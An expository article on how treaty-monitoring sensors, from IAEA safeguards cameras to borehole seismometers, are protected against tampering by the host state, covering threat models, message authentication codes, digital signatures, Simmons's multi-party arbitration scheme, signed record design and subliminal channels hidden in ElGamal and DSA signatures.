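# Authenticating treaty sensor data against tampering by the host state

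## Why a sensor on the host's territory is hard to trust

Many arms control and nonproliferation agreements depend on instruments inside the country they monitor, such as cameras overlooking ponds of spent reactor fuel, radiation detectors that monitor what passes through a doorway, and borehole seismometers that record ground motion that might come from an underground nuclear test. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, is a large user of such equipment. It uses a system of checks, called safeguards, to detect any diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons. By mid-2025 it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that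 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025.

A treaty sensor sits on the territory of the host, meaning the state being monitored together with its companies and facility operators. The host controls the building's doors, electricity and cable routes, and the staff who walk past the sensor every day. The inspector, meaning the state or agency that relies on the readings (arms control papers usually write "monitor" or "monitoring party"), has to decide from the numbers and pictures it receives whether the host has kept the agreement. A host that has broken the agreement has a strong motive to make the data look right, and it is alone with the equipment most of the time because the inspector's staff visit only occasionally.

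### The path of a reading

Suppose a gamma-ray detector hangs beside the exit of a fuel store, and a crane carries a spent fuel assembly past it. The detector turns each gamma ray that hits it into a small electrical pulse. A cable carries the pulses to a cabinet, often in another room, where a digitiser converts them into numbers, say a count for each second. A computer adds the time and stores the record. It then sends the record over a network to the inspector's headquarters or keeps it for an inspector to review on site; the IAEA uses both methods. Finally, an analyst checks whether the counts agree with the operator's declaration of what it moved and when.

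A host that wants to hide a removal can mislead a detector without touching it. It could bring in radiation sources or shielding to skew the measurement, as Tolk and Zendel (2009) warn in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, a briefing from the IAEA and Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The detector would still correctly measure the radiation that reaches it, so protecting the data afterward would only preserve readings that the host had staged.

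The host could also change the device. Smith and Sheen (2014), in *Front-End Electronics for Verification Measurements*, list sensor replacement among the high-priority tampering scenarios for the IAEA's unattended systems. More subtly, the host could leave the sensor in place and add a function to it. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, describes a "hidden switch" that lets an adversary make equipment work correctly during tests and give altered results in actual use. Even thorough performance testing will not find such a switch, because the equipment works correctly while it is being tested.

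The reading travels from the detector to the cabinet as a voltage on a wire, with no signature to authenticate it. Tedeschi, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Active Time-Domain Reflectometry for Unattended Safeguards Systems*, consider two attacks on this cable: physical intrusion, by a tap, splice, disconnection or replacement, and the injection of synthetic signals that imitate normal operation. The traditional defence is tamper-indicating conduit, a pipe that shows if anyone has opened it. But the runs are often 100 metres or more and pass through walls in awkward parts of the plant, and inspectors have to examine the pipe in detail on each visit. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, describe a case in which designers put the digitiser far from the sensors and builders ran the cables without such conduit. When the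 flaw was found, the facility needed several hundred metres of conduit, with sealed junction boxes because workers could pull the cable only through limited lengths. Placing the electronics closer to the sensors would have made much of that conduit unnecessary.

The digitiser's position also matters because the reading first becomes a number there, and that is the earliest point at which a device can attach a cryptographic proof of origin. Before the proof is attached, a host with access to the cabinet could easily rewrite a count. Afterwards the surroundings matter much less. Tolk and colleagues mention at least one installation that sends authenticated data over the host country's own network and stores them on the host's computers. A host in that position can still delete or delay records, but it cannot rewrite them unnoticed.

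The host state can also stop the data altogether, and a signature cannot authenticate a reading that was never taken. Ordinary breakdowns are rare. By the IAEA's count, fewer than one in a thousand uses of its digital surveillance, measurement and electronic seal systems ended in failure. Iran is an example of deliberate gaps. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) reports the agency's appeal for help there. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) reports that, as a result, the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material that it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. In November 2026 Iran was still telling the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

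### Authentication and certification

Both the host and the inspector have checks to make. Certification is the process by which the host gains confidence that a device is safe to use in its facilities and will reveal only the agreed information. This definition follows Brotz in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*. Authentication is the inspector's counterpart to certification, but the terminology is confusing.

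In US arms control usage, authentication means establishing that equipment gives correct results. The IAEA uses the word for establishing that data are valid, and calls the examination of equipment vulnerability assessment. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), a report by US government laboratory experts, describes this difference. The IAEA's safeguards glossary still fits it, defining authentication measures as assurance that information "actually comes from the particular equipment and is genuine". However, *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) uses the word for both jobs, so it is simplest to give each its own name. Equipment authentication is how the inspector gains confidence that a device works as agreed and that nobody has altered it. Data authentication is cryptographic proof that a reading came from a given device at a given time and has not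 changed since.

A sensor needs both an accurate detector and a key to sign its readings. If the detector is rigged, it can produce false readings with valid signatures, and if there is no key, anyone on the line can replace true readings. Brotz also separates correctness from completeness. Inspectors can examine one instrument to see whether it measures correctly, but they have to examine the whole system to see whether the measurements cover everything they need to. For example, a detector on one door won't detect fuel that leaves through another.

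### The assumed adversary

How much protection a sensor needs depends on who might attack it. According to Tolk and colleagues, the assumed adversary in the IAEA's vulnerability studies is the facility operator, supported by the host state. Tolk and Zendel call this the "National Level Threat" and describe what it can do.

The host state knows everything about the system except the passwords and the secret or private keys. It can probably obtain a copy of the equipment and rehearse attacks on it. It has a nation's computing resources, experts in cryptography and system penetration, and perhaps knowledge of unpublished operating-system flaws. It can manufacture exact counterfeits of enclosures, so an intruder who damages one while breaking in can replace it. It has full physical access to everything outside the tamper-indicating enclosures (housings built so that any entry leaves a lasting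 trace or sets off an alarm), including every signal and communications cable. It can pick up electromagnetic emissions and learn from them, for example, when a triggered measurement is under way. It can build complex radiation sources for deception. It also has plenty of time beside the equipment and can run the plant as it likes to see how the system responds.

The opening assumption is known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. The inspector therefore cannot rely on secrecy about how a camera works, and must rely on secret keys and an enclosure that is hard to get into without leaving a mark.

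Partners resent this distrust, and Tolk and Zendel report that they often ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Their reply is that in many cases such trust would allow the partner to alter the equipment or the data, and granting it would require a directive from the IAEA's Director General. They add that, without adequate protection, "I don't know" is the only valid answer to whether anyone has ever tampered with IAEA equipment. Tolk and colleagues point out that a lack of authentication can also harm an innocent host, because errors in unauthenticated data can put a legitimate plant under suspicion of diverting material.

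*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) doesn't start from the worst case, but assumes that both parties are committed to the agreement, officially and unofficially. Kouzes and colleagues would have the inspector ask which deceptions are possible, how likely the host is to try each one, and what it would lose if caught, before deciding how much checking is reasonable. The inspector has to set a limit because the cost of checking rises faster than the confidence it gives, which never reaches 100 percent. The worst case seems the better basis for designing a box that will stand unattended for years, since a host's intentions can change faster than the hardware. Estimates of likelihood are more useful for deciding how often to go and open it.

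### Hashes, shared keys and signatures

Three cryptographic tools recur in all of this. Take a record *m* that reads "detector 7, 14:05:00, 312 counts".

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, *H(m)*. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and changing 312 to 313 in a record flips about half of them. It is designed to make finding two records with the same fingerprint infeasible. Inspectors can therefore compare the hash of a device's software with that of a trusted "golden copy", as Brotz describes, and the comparison fails if a single bit differs. A hash can also serve as a commitment, because a host that hands over *H(m)* today and *m* next month cannot swap in a different record in between. But anyone can compute a hash without a secret, so a host that intercepts a record and changes 312 to 0 can hash the altered version and send a matching pair.

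A message authentication code uses a secret key *k* that the sensor and the inspector share. For each record *m*, the sensor computes a tag, *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), and sends it with the record. The inspector recomputes the tag and accepts the record if the two tags match. Without *k*, the host cannot make a valid tag for an altered record. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so the inspector cannot let the host check the tags, and cannot prove to a third country that the sensor, rather than the inspector, produced them.

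A digital signature uses two linked keys. The sensor keeps the private key and uses it to sign each record, usually by signing the record's hash, which is shorter. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one with that key alone. The host can therefore verify every reading that leaves its territory without being able to forge any. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a design for monitoring warheads that combines secret and public keys. A "Red Box" verifies that data came from authentic equipment, signs them and sends them to the host, which reviews them and forwards them to the inspector.

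A signature stays valid after the day it was made, so a host could record data on a quiet afternoon and replay it during a busy one. To prevent this, the signed record has to include the time or a running number, which is why Tolk and Zendel list the appropriate time window among the things data authentication must establish. Signing also doesn't hide the data. That requires separate encryption, and they advise treating all unencrypted data outside an enclosure as already shared with the host.

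### Two demands that pull against each other

The inspector wants a device that the host cannot influence. Ideally, the inspector's own people would build it, seal it, load the keys and be the last to touch it. But the host wants to examine the device fully, because it is a foreign government's electronics placed next to a warhead or a sensitive process. The device might contain a transmitter, or it might reveal information without one. Tolk gives the example of a short counting time, which would indicate a stronger radiation source. Host specialists therefore test for radio, cable and acoustic emissions and look for such side channels. Afterwards, they allow only personnel they trust to be alone with the equipment, while the inspector would like to apply the same rule to them.

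MacArthur and colleagues consider either demand fairly easy to satisfy by itself. But both parties want to be the last to handle the device, because whoever has it last could tamper with it. The inspector could add a way to leak information, or the host could add a hidden switch. The researchers' design rules call for no secret keys and no "black boxes" from either side, yet data authentication needs a secret key. A host that could read a sensor's private key could forge its readings, so any signing device has at least one part that the host may not fully inspect.

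The host and the inspector also need different degrees of assurance. According to MacArthur and colleagues, the host requires total confidence in certification and the inspector only "appropriate" confidence in authentication, although either can veto a design. This makes some sense, because an inspector can repeat a doubtful measurement but a host cannot take back a leaked warhead design. Arms control designers often address the host's worry with an information barrier, which is hardware and procedures that measure a secret object but release only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. This makes the inspector's position worse in one respect, because a pass result offers very little to cross-check. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, expects the host to want to own and closely vet any digital computer involved, leaving the inspector unsure how to gain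 confidence in the code. Letting the inspector pick at random among identical devices eases this conflict, which also arises in recent proposals for monitoring AI data centres.

### Two states or one agency

The terms of inspection depend on who does the inspecting. Bilateral weapons treaties have historically set reciprocal limits, and as Brotz notes, each party is then host at home and inspector abroad. A government that wins its inspectors the right to open, seal or carry away equipment must normally grant the same right to the other side's. That restrains both parties from asking too much. It also gives each a direct interest in a method that works, because each will rely abroad on the same device it finds intrusive at home.

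An agency such as the IAEA checks the declarations of many states but has no territory of its own to open in return, so the host gets no matching inspection of anyone else. Padilla and Valencia note in *Arms Control Verification Technologies* that arms control devices have mostly come out of closed bilateral negotiation, whereas states and outside researchers can become familiar with safeguards technology and suggest improvements to it. This openness helps expose mistakes, and it adds little risk if the adversary already knows the design. But wide use carries a risk that a one-off bilateral instrument avoids, because a flaw that one host discovers in a standard camera may be exploitable in every other country that has the same model.

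A government that inspects a treaty partner mainly has to satisfy itself, and it can weigh the readings against its own intelligence. The IAEA has to defend its conclusions to member states, which may include the accused state and its allies, so it must be able to show where its readings came from. It has to keep its conclusions independent even when it shares instruments with an operator to save money and effort.

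## Signing readings that the host is allowed to read

In the early 1970s Sandia designed seismic stations to check compliance with a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The stations would stand in the Soviet Union, with their instruments in boreholes, and send data to the United States. The Soviet government had to be able to read everything that left a station, because the United States could otherwise have used the link to send home information that the treaty did not cover. The US government had to be sure that Soviet engineers, who could read and check every message, could not forge one that American analysts would accept.

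Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, called this authentication without secrecy. Treaty monitoring was apparently the first application to need it, as Simmons writes in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988). Older methods relied on secrecy to authenticate messages. In a common US military procedure, the sender and the receiver each held a sealed packet containing the same random string. The sender opened one packet, appended the string to the message and encrypted both. The receiver decrypted the result, opened the other packet and compared the strings. The encryption was essential because anyone who could see the string could cut it off a genuine message and attach it to a false one. The host could not have read the messages from a monitoring station that used this procedure.

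### One shared key, handed over late

In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its data unencrypted and add a short authenticator computed from the whole message with a secret key. This was an early message authentication code. The US Federal Reserve later used a tidier version for electronic payments, and it shows how such a code works. The sender cuts the message into blocks of 64 bits, *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, and encrypts them in a chain:

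*c*₁ = E(*k*, *m*₁ ⊕ *v*), then *c*ᵢ = E(*k*, *m*ᵢ ⊕ *c*ᵢ₋₁)

Here E is the encryption function, *k* is the secret key, *v* is a secret starting value and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. Only the last result goes out with the message. Because each step feeds into the next, that result depends on every bit of the text, and someone without the key has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of guessing it.

The host could now read the seismic data as they went out, but it could not read the authenticator, which might have contained a hidden report on something else. The inspector therefore gave the host the key after each transmission, and the host recomputed the authenticator to check that it matched. To hide a message there undetected, the inspector would have had to find a key that turned the seismic data into the authenticator it wanted. The host would have had to solve the same kind of problem to forge a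 reading, so both sides relied on the strength of the same cipher.

The inspector could give the host the key only after a transmission ended, because the key that checks an authenticator can also make one. Until then, the host had to trust that the authenticator contained no hidden information. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, warns that this might be an unacceptable risk with a very long message. The designers could reduce the period of trust almost to zero by giving each short block of data its own key and releasing that key after little more than the delay of a two-way satellite link. As with any shared-key scheme, the inspector would still have no proof to show a third country.

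### Two keys

Public-key cryptography, which appeared in the open literature several years later, removed the wait. The United States would put a secret encryption key in the borehole with the seismometer, in a package that destroyed the key if anyone tampered with it. It would give the matching decryption key to the Soviet Union in advance, and perhaps to other countries. Anyone with the decryption key can read data encrypted this way. The encryption serves as a digital signature, although most modern signatures leave the record readable and attach a separate value to it.

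The station would encrypt its own number, the date, the time and a message number along with the ground motion. The host could hold each message in a buffer while it decrypted the message and confirmed that it contained only the agreed data, then release it. The inspector would decrypt the same message and accept it only if it contained the expected identifiers. Neither side had to trust the other about the visible content, even temporarily. However, Simmons himself showed that a sender can hide further information in its choice among several valid ciphertexts.

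### The odds of a forgery

Besides being useful labels, the identifiers make authentication possible. If every string of bits decrypted to an acceptable message, the inspector would have no grounds for rejecting any. Some of the content therefore has to be redundant, meaning that the inspector knows it beforehand.

Simmons gives an example with a reading of 48 bits followed by 16 zeros. The encrypted message is 64 bits long, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible ciphertexts. Only 2⁴⁸ of them decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros. If the cipher scatters these evenly among the rest, a forger who sends a random ciphertext succeeds with probability

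2⁴⁸ / 2⁶⁴ = 2⁻¹⁶ = 1 / 65,536.

More generally, *r* redundant bits reduce the chance that a blind guess succeeds to 2⁻ʳ. In *The Practice of Authentication*, Simmons (1986) distinguishes two ways to use such a guess. In impersonation, the forger sends a message when the station has sent none. In substitution, the forger intercepts a genuine message and replaces it with another, which gives the forger a real ciphertext to study first.

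The one-in-65,536 chance applies to a forger who has to send each guess to find out whether it works. A host that holds the decryption key can instead decrypt random ciphertexts on its own computer until one ends in 16 zeros, which takes 65,536 attempts on average, and send only that one. The resulting reading is random, but the host can repeat the search until it gets one it likes. Getting a reading in the quietest thousandth of the range would take about 65 million attempts, still very little work for a computer. Sixteen redundant bits are therefore far too few when the host can check messages itself. Each additional bit doubles the work, and with 128 redundant bits in total the search would take about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. A shared secret key allows a shorter authenticator, because the host cannot test guesses in private and tens of thousands of rejected messages would reveal the attempt.

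All of this assumes that the host cannot work out the secret key. Simmons illustrates the importance of this assumption with a system that uses one bit of information, 63 redundant bits and the Data Encryption Standard, a US government cipher with 2⁵⁶ possible keys. A blind guess succeeds about once in 10¹⁹ tries. Yet according to a theorem on authentication, no system with *N* keys can keep an opponent's chance below 1/√*N*, which here is 2⁻²⁸, or about four in a billion. The theorem assumes an opponent with unlimited computing power, who could take one genuine message, try every key until one fitted, and then forge at will. The practical system seems to do better than this limit only because nobody in the 1980s could search all the keys. Modern hardware can, so a treaty that runs for decades needs keys long enough to leave a wide safety margin and a way to replace the algorithm.

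An attacker can also break an algorithm without searching through all its keys. Simmons's 1985 paper used a new signature scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir as one of its two main examples. According to the paper's postscript, J. M. Pollard broke that scheme in the week after the conference where Simmons presented it.

### When the host says the inspector invented the violation

With two keys, the inspector can be certain that a reading is genuine but may be unable to convince anyone else. The inspector loaded the secret key into the station, so it can also produce messages that pass as the station's. If it publishes a record of an illegal test, the host can call the record an American forgery, and the inspector cannot disprove this.

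Whether that matters depends on how the inspector plans to respond to a violation. Simmons points out that a government only has to convince itself if it will respond by leaving the treaty or resuming its own tests, as the United States did in 1962 after the Soviet Union broke a moratorium. A government that wants the United Nations or its allies to act needs evidence that it could not have made up.

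Sandia first considered building one key from secret contributions by the host, the inspector and an arbiter, so that none of them would know it. The logic was sound, but Simmons reports that the designers could not solve the problem of trust in the equipment. Presumably one device would have had to combine the three contributions, and whoever built it could have made it leak the key.

The designers gave each party a box of its own instead. The host, the inspector and the arbiter would each build an authentication unit, load it with a secret key that nobody else knew, and place it in the borehole. They would share all the decryption keys. The units work in a chain, so that if the host's unit came first and the arbiter's last, a reading *m* would leave the ground as

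*c* = E_arbiter(E_inspector(E_host(*m*))).

Anyone with the three decryption keys can undo the layers in reverse order and read *m*. A forger needs all three secret keys to make a false *c*, because no layer can be faked without its key. Simmons calls this the "fourth, and hopefully final" version of the system in *Verification of Treaty Compliance* (1983) and describes it again in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988).

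Suppose the inspector produces a message that records an explosion, and the host accuses the inspector of forging it. The arbiter removes the three layers and finds the right station number, date and message number. The inspector could not have added the arbiter's layer, and the arbiter knows whether it has kept its own key secret, so it can reject the accusation without relying on either government's word. Strictly, the arbiter can certify only that the station could have sent the message under the agreed procedure, but the designers can make the chance that it came from anywhere else as small as they like.

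The host might respond by publishing its secret key and arguing that the signatures are now meaningless. The inspector would then have two of the three keys, which is still not enough to forge a message. The host and the arbiter together could not deceive the inspector, because they would lack its key. But by revealing both of their keys, they could make it look possible that the inspector had forged the message. The inspector would then know the truth but be unable to prove it, as it would have been from the start under the simpler two-key system. Adding more arbiters makes this less likely, since all of them would have to collude with the host.

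The parties don't have to use the same algorithm or key length, so no government has to rely on a cipher that its adversary chose, and a flaw in one cipher does not compromise the whole chain. But a chain in series stops if any unit fails, so a host could cut off the data by making its own unit break down. The host also has to certify two foreign boxes instead of one. Simmons assumes that the sensor and its electronics can already be trusted, which leaves manipulation of the data as the only danger. Without that assumption, the owner of the first unit could alter a reading before the other units received it, unless they had their own connection to the sensor.

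Simmons also devised a form of arbitration that stays secure against unlimited computing power, described in *Authentication codes that permit arbitration* (1987). His smallest example sends the result of a coin toss using eight possible messages. The receiver secretly chooses four that it will accept, two for heads and two for tails, and tells the arbiter. The arbiter picks one from each pair and tells only the sender. A receiver that invents a message has to guess which of a pair the arbiter will certify, and it fails half the time. A sender that wants to disown a message later has to find one that the receiver will accept but the arbiter won't certify, and it also fails half the time. Larger codes can make cheating as unlikely as the parties want, but they use up too much secret material to suit a seismometer that transmits all day.

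### What goes into a signed record

Treaty designers later adopted ordinary public-key signatures. Sandia National Laboratories' *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) describes a module built on the US government's Digital Signature Standard. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommends public keys for any treaty with many members. The International Monitoring System, the worldwide network set up to detect nuclear tests under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, uses public-key signatures. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) explains that a security token generates the private key and that both the International Data Centre and national data centres check the signatures.

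This partly answers the accusation that Simmons's chain was meant to defeat. If the key was generated inside the token and never left it, the inspector has no copy to forge with. A host that wants to disown a record then has to argue that somebody rigged the token or extracted the key. The dispute is then over who built the hardware rather than who holds the key. An outsider may find that hard to settle, whereas Simmons's arbiter could rely on a box it had made itself.

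A signature protects only the data it covers, so designers must choose each record's contents with particular attacks in mind. Suppose the gamma detector from the earlier example has reached its 4,118th record.

| Field | Example | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 312 counts | None by itself; the other fields protect it |
| Device identity | Detector 7 | Substitution: the host presents a genuine record from a detector in an empty corridor as one from the fuel store |
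| Time | 14:05:00 and the date | Replay: the host sends yesterday's quiet record again today |
| Sequence number | 4,118 | Deletion and reordering: the inspector receives 4,117 and then 4,119 |
| Previous hash | Hash of record 4,117 | Rewriting of history: a changed earlier record no longer matches the hash in the next one |
| Signature | Computed over all the fields above | Alteration: if the host changes 312 to 0, or changes any label, the check fails |

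The signature has to cover all the fields in a record together. If the device signed the reading and the time separately, a host could combine a quiet reading from one record with the time from another, and both signatures would still be valid.

Sequence numbers are vulnerable at restarts, and the host can force a restart because it controls the electricity. If a power cut set the counter back to 1, the host could pass off old low-numbered records as new ones. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010), an internet standard for protecting computer logs, deals with this by adding a session number that has to rise at every restart. The device must therefore keep the last session number while it has no power, or take a new one from a clock that keeps running.

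The same standard describes how a reviewer can find missing messages. The logging computer sends its messages unsigned, then sends signed blocks that each contain the hashes of a run of messages and the number of the first. The reviewer checks each block's signature, looks for a received message that matches each hash, and copies the matches into a clean log under their proper numbers. A message that is already in the log is a replay, and a number with no message marks a loss. The blocks have their own counter, so the reviewer can also tell if a block is missing. One signature covers many messages, but a message can't be authenticated until its block arrives.

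Using fewer signatures matters for small devices. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a family of Sandia monitoring sensors, including door switches, motion detectors and cameras. Each sensor signs all its data at the source, numbers every message and destroys its private key if it detects tampering. The original Digital Signature Algorithm required a lot of computing, so Sandia switched to an elliptic-curve version and built its own low-power processor for it.

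The previous hash in each record helps reveal tampering if the private key leaks. A host that stole the key could sign a false version of record 4,118 with the correct number and time. But if the inspector already held record 4,200, the false version would not match the chain of hashes leading up to it. The host would have to replace every record from 4,118 onwards, including those the inspector had already stored.

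The inspector cannot tell from record numbers or hashes that the end of a sequence is missing. If the host blocks everything after record 4,118, the inspector receives a valid chain with no gaps that ends at that record. The inspector can notice the missing records only if it knows when the next one is due, which is a reason for devices to report on a fixed schedule even when nothing has happened.

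Seismic station records also include a status field. According to Guralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual*, which covers equipment that uses the monitoring network's data format, this field uses input from anti-tamper lines and from temperature and voltage sensors. When a signature covers the field, a host that opens the vault cannot erase the alarm from a record and keep the ground-motion data without invalidating the signature.

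Commands sent to the station also need signatures. A forged calibration command could disturb a seismometer at the moment of a test, and the resulting data would still carry a valid signature. The monitoring network therefore applies the same signing requirements to calibration commands and key changes, and the station must authenticate every remote command before executing it.

### What a valid signature does not prove

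A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these exact bits. It shows that the bits came from detector 7 only if the key has never been anywhere else. As Kelsey and colleagues put it, a party that controls a private key "can sign anything it pleases". The inspector's confidence therefore depends on the enclosure around the key and the key's history since its creation. The signature algorithm cannot make up for a weakness in either.

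The time in a record comes from the device's clock, which may be wrong. If an outside signal sets the clock, the host may be able to supply a false one. The inspector knows that a record was signed no later than when it arrived. To establish an earliest possible time, the inspector can send the device a fresh random number to include in the next record, since the device could not have signed that number before receiving it.

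A failed signature is also ambiguous, because interference on the line can corrupt a message just as an attacker can. The International Data Centre sensibly does not use data with failed signatures to detect events, but this means a host could keep a station's data out of the analysis by corrupting a few bits in each message. The inspector would see the failures but would still have to work out whether the host or interference had caused them.

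A signature also cannot expose a staged reading. If a host muffled one seismometer during a test, the station would send out correctly signed records of quiet ground, while stations in other countries might record the explosion. The monitoring network's analysts therefore watch each station's background noise for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the other stations.

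## Hidden messages inside valid signatures

In Simmons's borehole scheme, the host could check the visible content of every message before releasing it, but could not rule out a message hidden in the signature. Many signature schemes allow a large number of valid signatures for the same record, and a station that the inspector built could encode a message in its choice of signature. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. The host cannot detect the hidden message, because the reading is correct and the signature passes every check whether or not the choice carries one.

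### Counting missiles without finding them

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of these channels to 1978. The United States, as the host, was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, puts the number of missiles at 100. Giant trucks would have moved them around at random, and observers could not have told a loaded truck from an empty one. The Soviet Union would have had to hit all 1,000 silos to be sure of destroying the missiles.

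Klaus Schmeh describes the equipment on ScienceBlogs, relying on a chapter that Simmons published in 1996. Each silo would have contained a sealed unit that destroyed itself if anyone opened it. The unit would have held a transmitter, a Soviet-built cryptographic module and sensors to detect a missile. When the Soviets queried a unit, it would send "missile" or "no missile" with a cryptographic checksum that the Americans could not forge. Each unit also stored a serial number, and only the Americans knew which number belonged to which silo. If more than 100 units reported a missile, the Soviets would know that the United States had broken the agreement.

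The defence contractor TRW had developed this system with the National Security Agency (NSA), and the experts had already approved it when it reached Sandia, which was to help with the hardware. Simmons saw that the Soviets could design their module so that its checksums also carried information about location. *Nuclear Command and Control* points out that ten bits would be enough to identify a silo, because ten bits can take 1,024 values. The first subliminal channels could carry only a couple of bits, but at two bits per answer, five answers from the same unit would supply all ten.

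According to Schmeh, the NSA responded that the trick worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the system, and Simmons attributed this to its cost.

Some of the story is doubtful. Simmons wrote it down about twenty years later, partly from notes he no longer understood, and Schmeh could not reconstruct the original method from his account. One of Schmeh's readers also doubted that SALT II, the US–Soviet arms limitation agreement of 1979, required any reduction in Minuteman missiles, and suggested that Simmons might have meant the MX, later named Peacekeeper. This seems plausible, since *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* (Sevin, 2019) describes the Air Force's search under President Carter for a successor to the Minuteman III and a way of basing it that would survive an attack. The cryptographic problem is the same for either missile.

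### Two ciphertexts for one message

The simplest subliminal channel carries one bit. The station has two secret encryption keys, *e*₁ and *e*₂, but the host believes it has only one. The two keys turn the same message into different ciphertexts, and the host's decryption key turns both back into that message. The station uses *e*₁ to send a hidden 0 and *e*₂ to send a hidden 1.

The host decrypts the ciphertext, finds the seismic reading it expected and lets the message through. The inspector also decrypts it, then encrypts the reading again with each of the two keys to see which result matches the ciphertext that arrived. As Simmons remarks, the host is technically right that nothing is hidden in the message.

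In this version, the hidden bit weakens the inspector's protection against forgery. If every reading has two acceptable ciphertexts, then with 16 redundant bits a forger's chance of guessing one blindly rises from one in 65,536 to one in 32,768. Digital signatures removed this tradeoff. Simmons found that in two schemes published in the mid-1980s, about a third of the bits in a signed message were used for neither the message nor its authentication, and a sender could fill them with anything.

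### A worked example

One of those schemes was ElGamal's, which is still useful for showing how the trick works. The numbers in this example are far too small to be secure. The prime 23 and the base 5 are public. The station's private key is 7, and its public key is 5⁷ mod 23 = 17, where "mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23.

To sign the open message 11, an honest station picks a secret random number *r* that shares no factor with 22. It computes *x* = 5ʳ mod 23, then finds the *y* for which

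11 = 7*x* + *ry* (mod 22).

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). The second calculation uses 22 because the powers of 5 modulo 23 repeat every 22 steps.

A dishonest station uses its hidden message in place of the random number. If the hidden message is 3, then

*x* = 5³ mod 23 = 125 mod 23 = 10,

and *y* has to satisfy 11 = 70 + 3*y* (mod 22). This reduces to 3*y* = 7 (mod 22), so *y* = 17, since 3 × 17 = 51 = 7 (mod 22). The station sends the message 11 with the signature (10, 17).

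The host checks the signature with the public key by testing whether 17ˣ × *x*ʸ equals 5¹¹ modulo 23. With *x* = 10 and *y* = 17, 17¹⁰ is 4 and 10¹⁷ is 17 modulo 23. Their product is 68, which leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 23. The signature is valid because 5¹¹ leaves the same remainder.

The inspector, who knows the private key 7, can use it to recover the hidden message *r*. Subtracting 7 × 10 from 11 leaves 7 modulo 22, and solving 17*r* = 7 (mod 22) gives *r* = 3.

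If the station had wanted to send 5 instead, the signature on the same open message would have been (20, 5), which is also valid. With numbers this small, the host could list the powers of the base, 5, and see that 10 is the third. With a prime hundreds of digits long, it cannot do that in general, but it could still test guesses. If it suspected that the hidden messages were silo numbers, it could raise the base to each of 1,000 numbers and compare the results with the first number in the signature. The sender therefore has to scramble the hidden message with a secret random string that the reader also holds. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) recommends this for a similar channel.

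### Reading the channel without the private key

Anyone who can read this ElGamal channel can also forge the station's signatures, because both require the private key. An inspector that loaded the key into the station already has it, so the inspector loses nothing more by using the channel. But if the station generated its own key and never released it, the inspector cannot read the hidden message.

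The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), which Sandia chose for its 1992 treaty module, has narrower channels without this limitation. A DSA signature also has two parts, and the first, called *r*, depends on a fresh random number *k*. The device can keep trying values of *k* until ten agreed bits of *r* match the hidden message. This takes about 1,024 attempts, and the reader only needs to know which bits to check.

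Schneier describes a version that is harder to detect. The maker of a signing chip secretly chooses 14 prime numbers. Each prime carries one bit, set by whether *r* leaves the same remainder as some square number when divided by that prime. Only one value of *k* in 16,384 gives all 14 bits correctly, but a chip that tried 10,000 values a second would typically find one in under two seconds. Schneier uses the channel to steal the 160-bit private key. Ten of the bits hold a piece of the key, and the other four identify which of the 16 pieces it is. If the chip picks the pieces at random, the maker needs about 54 signatures on average to collect the whole key. With the key, an inspector that had built the chip could switch to the wide channel, which carries 160 hidden bits in every signature.

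The inspector also has reason to worry. If the host or one of its companies supplied the chip, the host could collect the key from signatures it is entitled to read, then forge records. Schneier notes that even a victim who knows what is happening cannot prove it while the 14 primes stay secret.

The harm a hidden message can do depends on what information the device holds. A sealed seismometer that can sense only ground motion could leak little through its signatures that it does not already send openly. A device beside a warhead may hold information worth far more than ten bits. The host should therefore limit what a device can sense and store, whatever signature it uses.

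### Allowing only one valid signature

The most direct remedy is a scheme that allows only one valid signature per record under a given public key. The station then cannot choose among signatures to encode a message, and the host's usual verification confirms that the signature contains nothing extra. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends RSA, the widely used public-key system, over DSA for this reason.

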